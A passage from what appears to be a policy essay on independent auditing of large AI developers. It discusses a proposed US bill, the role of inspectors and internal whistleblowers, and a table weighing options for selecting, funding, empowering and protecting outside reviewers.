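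Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. This would go further than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks compliance, and would directly address whether a risk officer has enough power. The authorities could also withdraw a lenient verifier's licence.

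A government inspector with the power to stop a launch would still need to know about a problem before acting on it. In the nine-day launch, an inspector would learn about the second score most quickly if the evaluation lead mentioned it. The inspector might eventually find it in the test logs, but only after searching through many irrelevant results. Companies with outside inspectors therefore still need people inside who can speak freely. Inspectors could make internal independence more valuable by giving those people someone to tell who can act.

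### Design choices

The table gives one fairly demanding option for each main choice in designing a system of outside reviews. A legislature could adopt some of these options without the others, but they depend on one another to some extent. For example, guaranteed access is of limited use to a reviewer who fears losing next year's contract, and a strict penalty gives managers more reason to punish whoever reveals a problem.

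| Choice | Option | Objection it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | A public body assigns an accredited team and replaces it every few years | Auditors depend on the companies that hire them | The list of qualified teams will be short, and each new team must learn how the company works |
| Who pays | Large developers contribute to a common fund in proportion to revenue, and the fund pays a fixed fee | Auditors want repeat business, and fixed costs favour the largest companies | Someone must run the fund, and too low a fee will buy a superficial review |
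| Access | Reviewers choose which launches to examine, read original records on site and interview staff privately, without access to model weights | Offices may exist only on paper, informal power leaves few traces in charters, and wider access would threaten secrets | Reviews take up safety staff's time, some risk of leaks remains, and people may put less in writing |
| Publication | The reviewer publishes the conclusion, what the review left out, any redactions it disputes and an expiry date | A clean report can create false confidence, and findings go out of date | Competitors may learn something useful, and staff may be less candid if they fear seeing their words in print |
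| Consequences | A regulator can hold the next major launch until the company fixes specified failures | Companies can accept a critical report and change nothing | A mistaken finding could delay a safe and useful model, and companies will put more pressure on reviewers |
| Protection of staff | The board must approve the dismissal or pay of senior risk staff, and the law protects people who object internally as well as those who go to a regulator | Managers can punish objectors informally, and frightened staff won't talk to reviewers | Companies will find it harder to remove a risk officer who is bad at the job, and must deal with some unfounded complaints |
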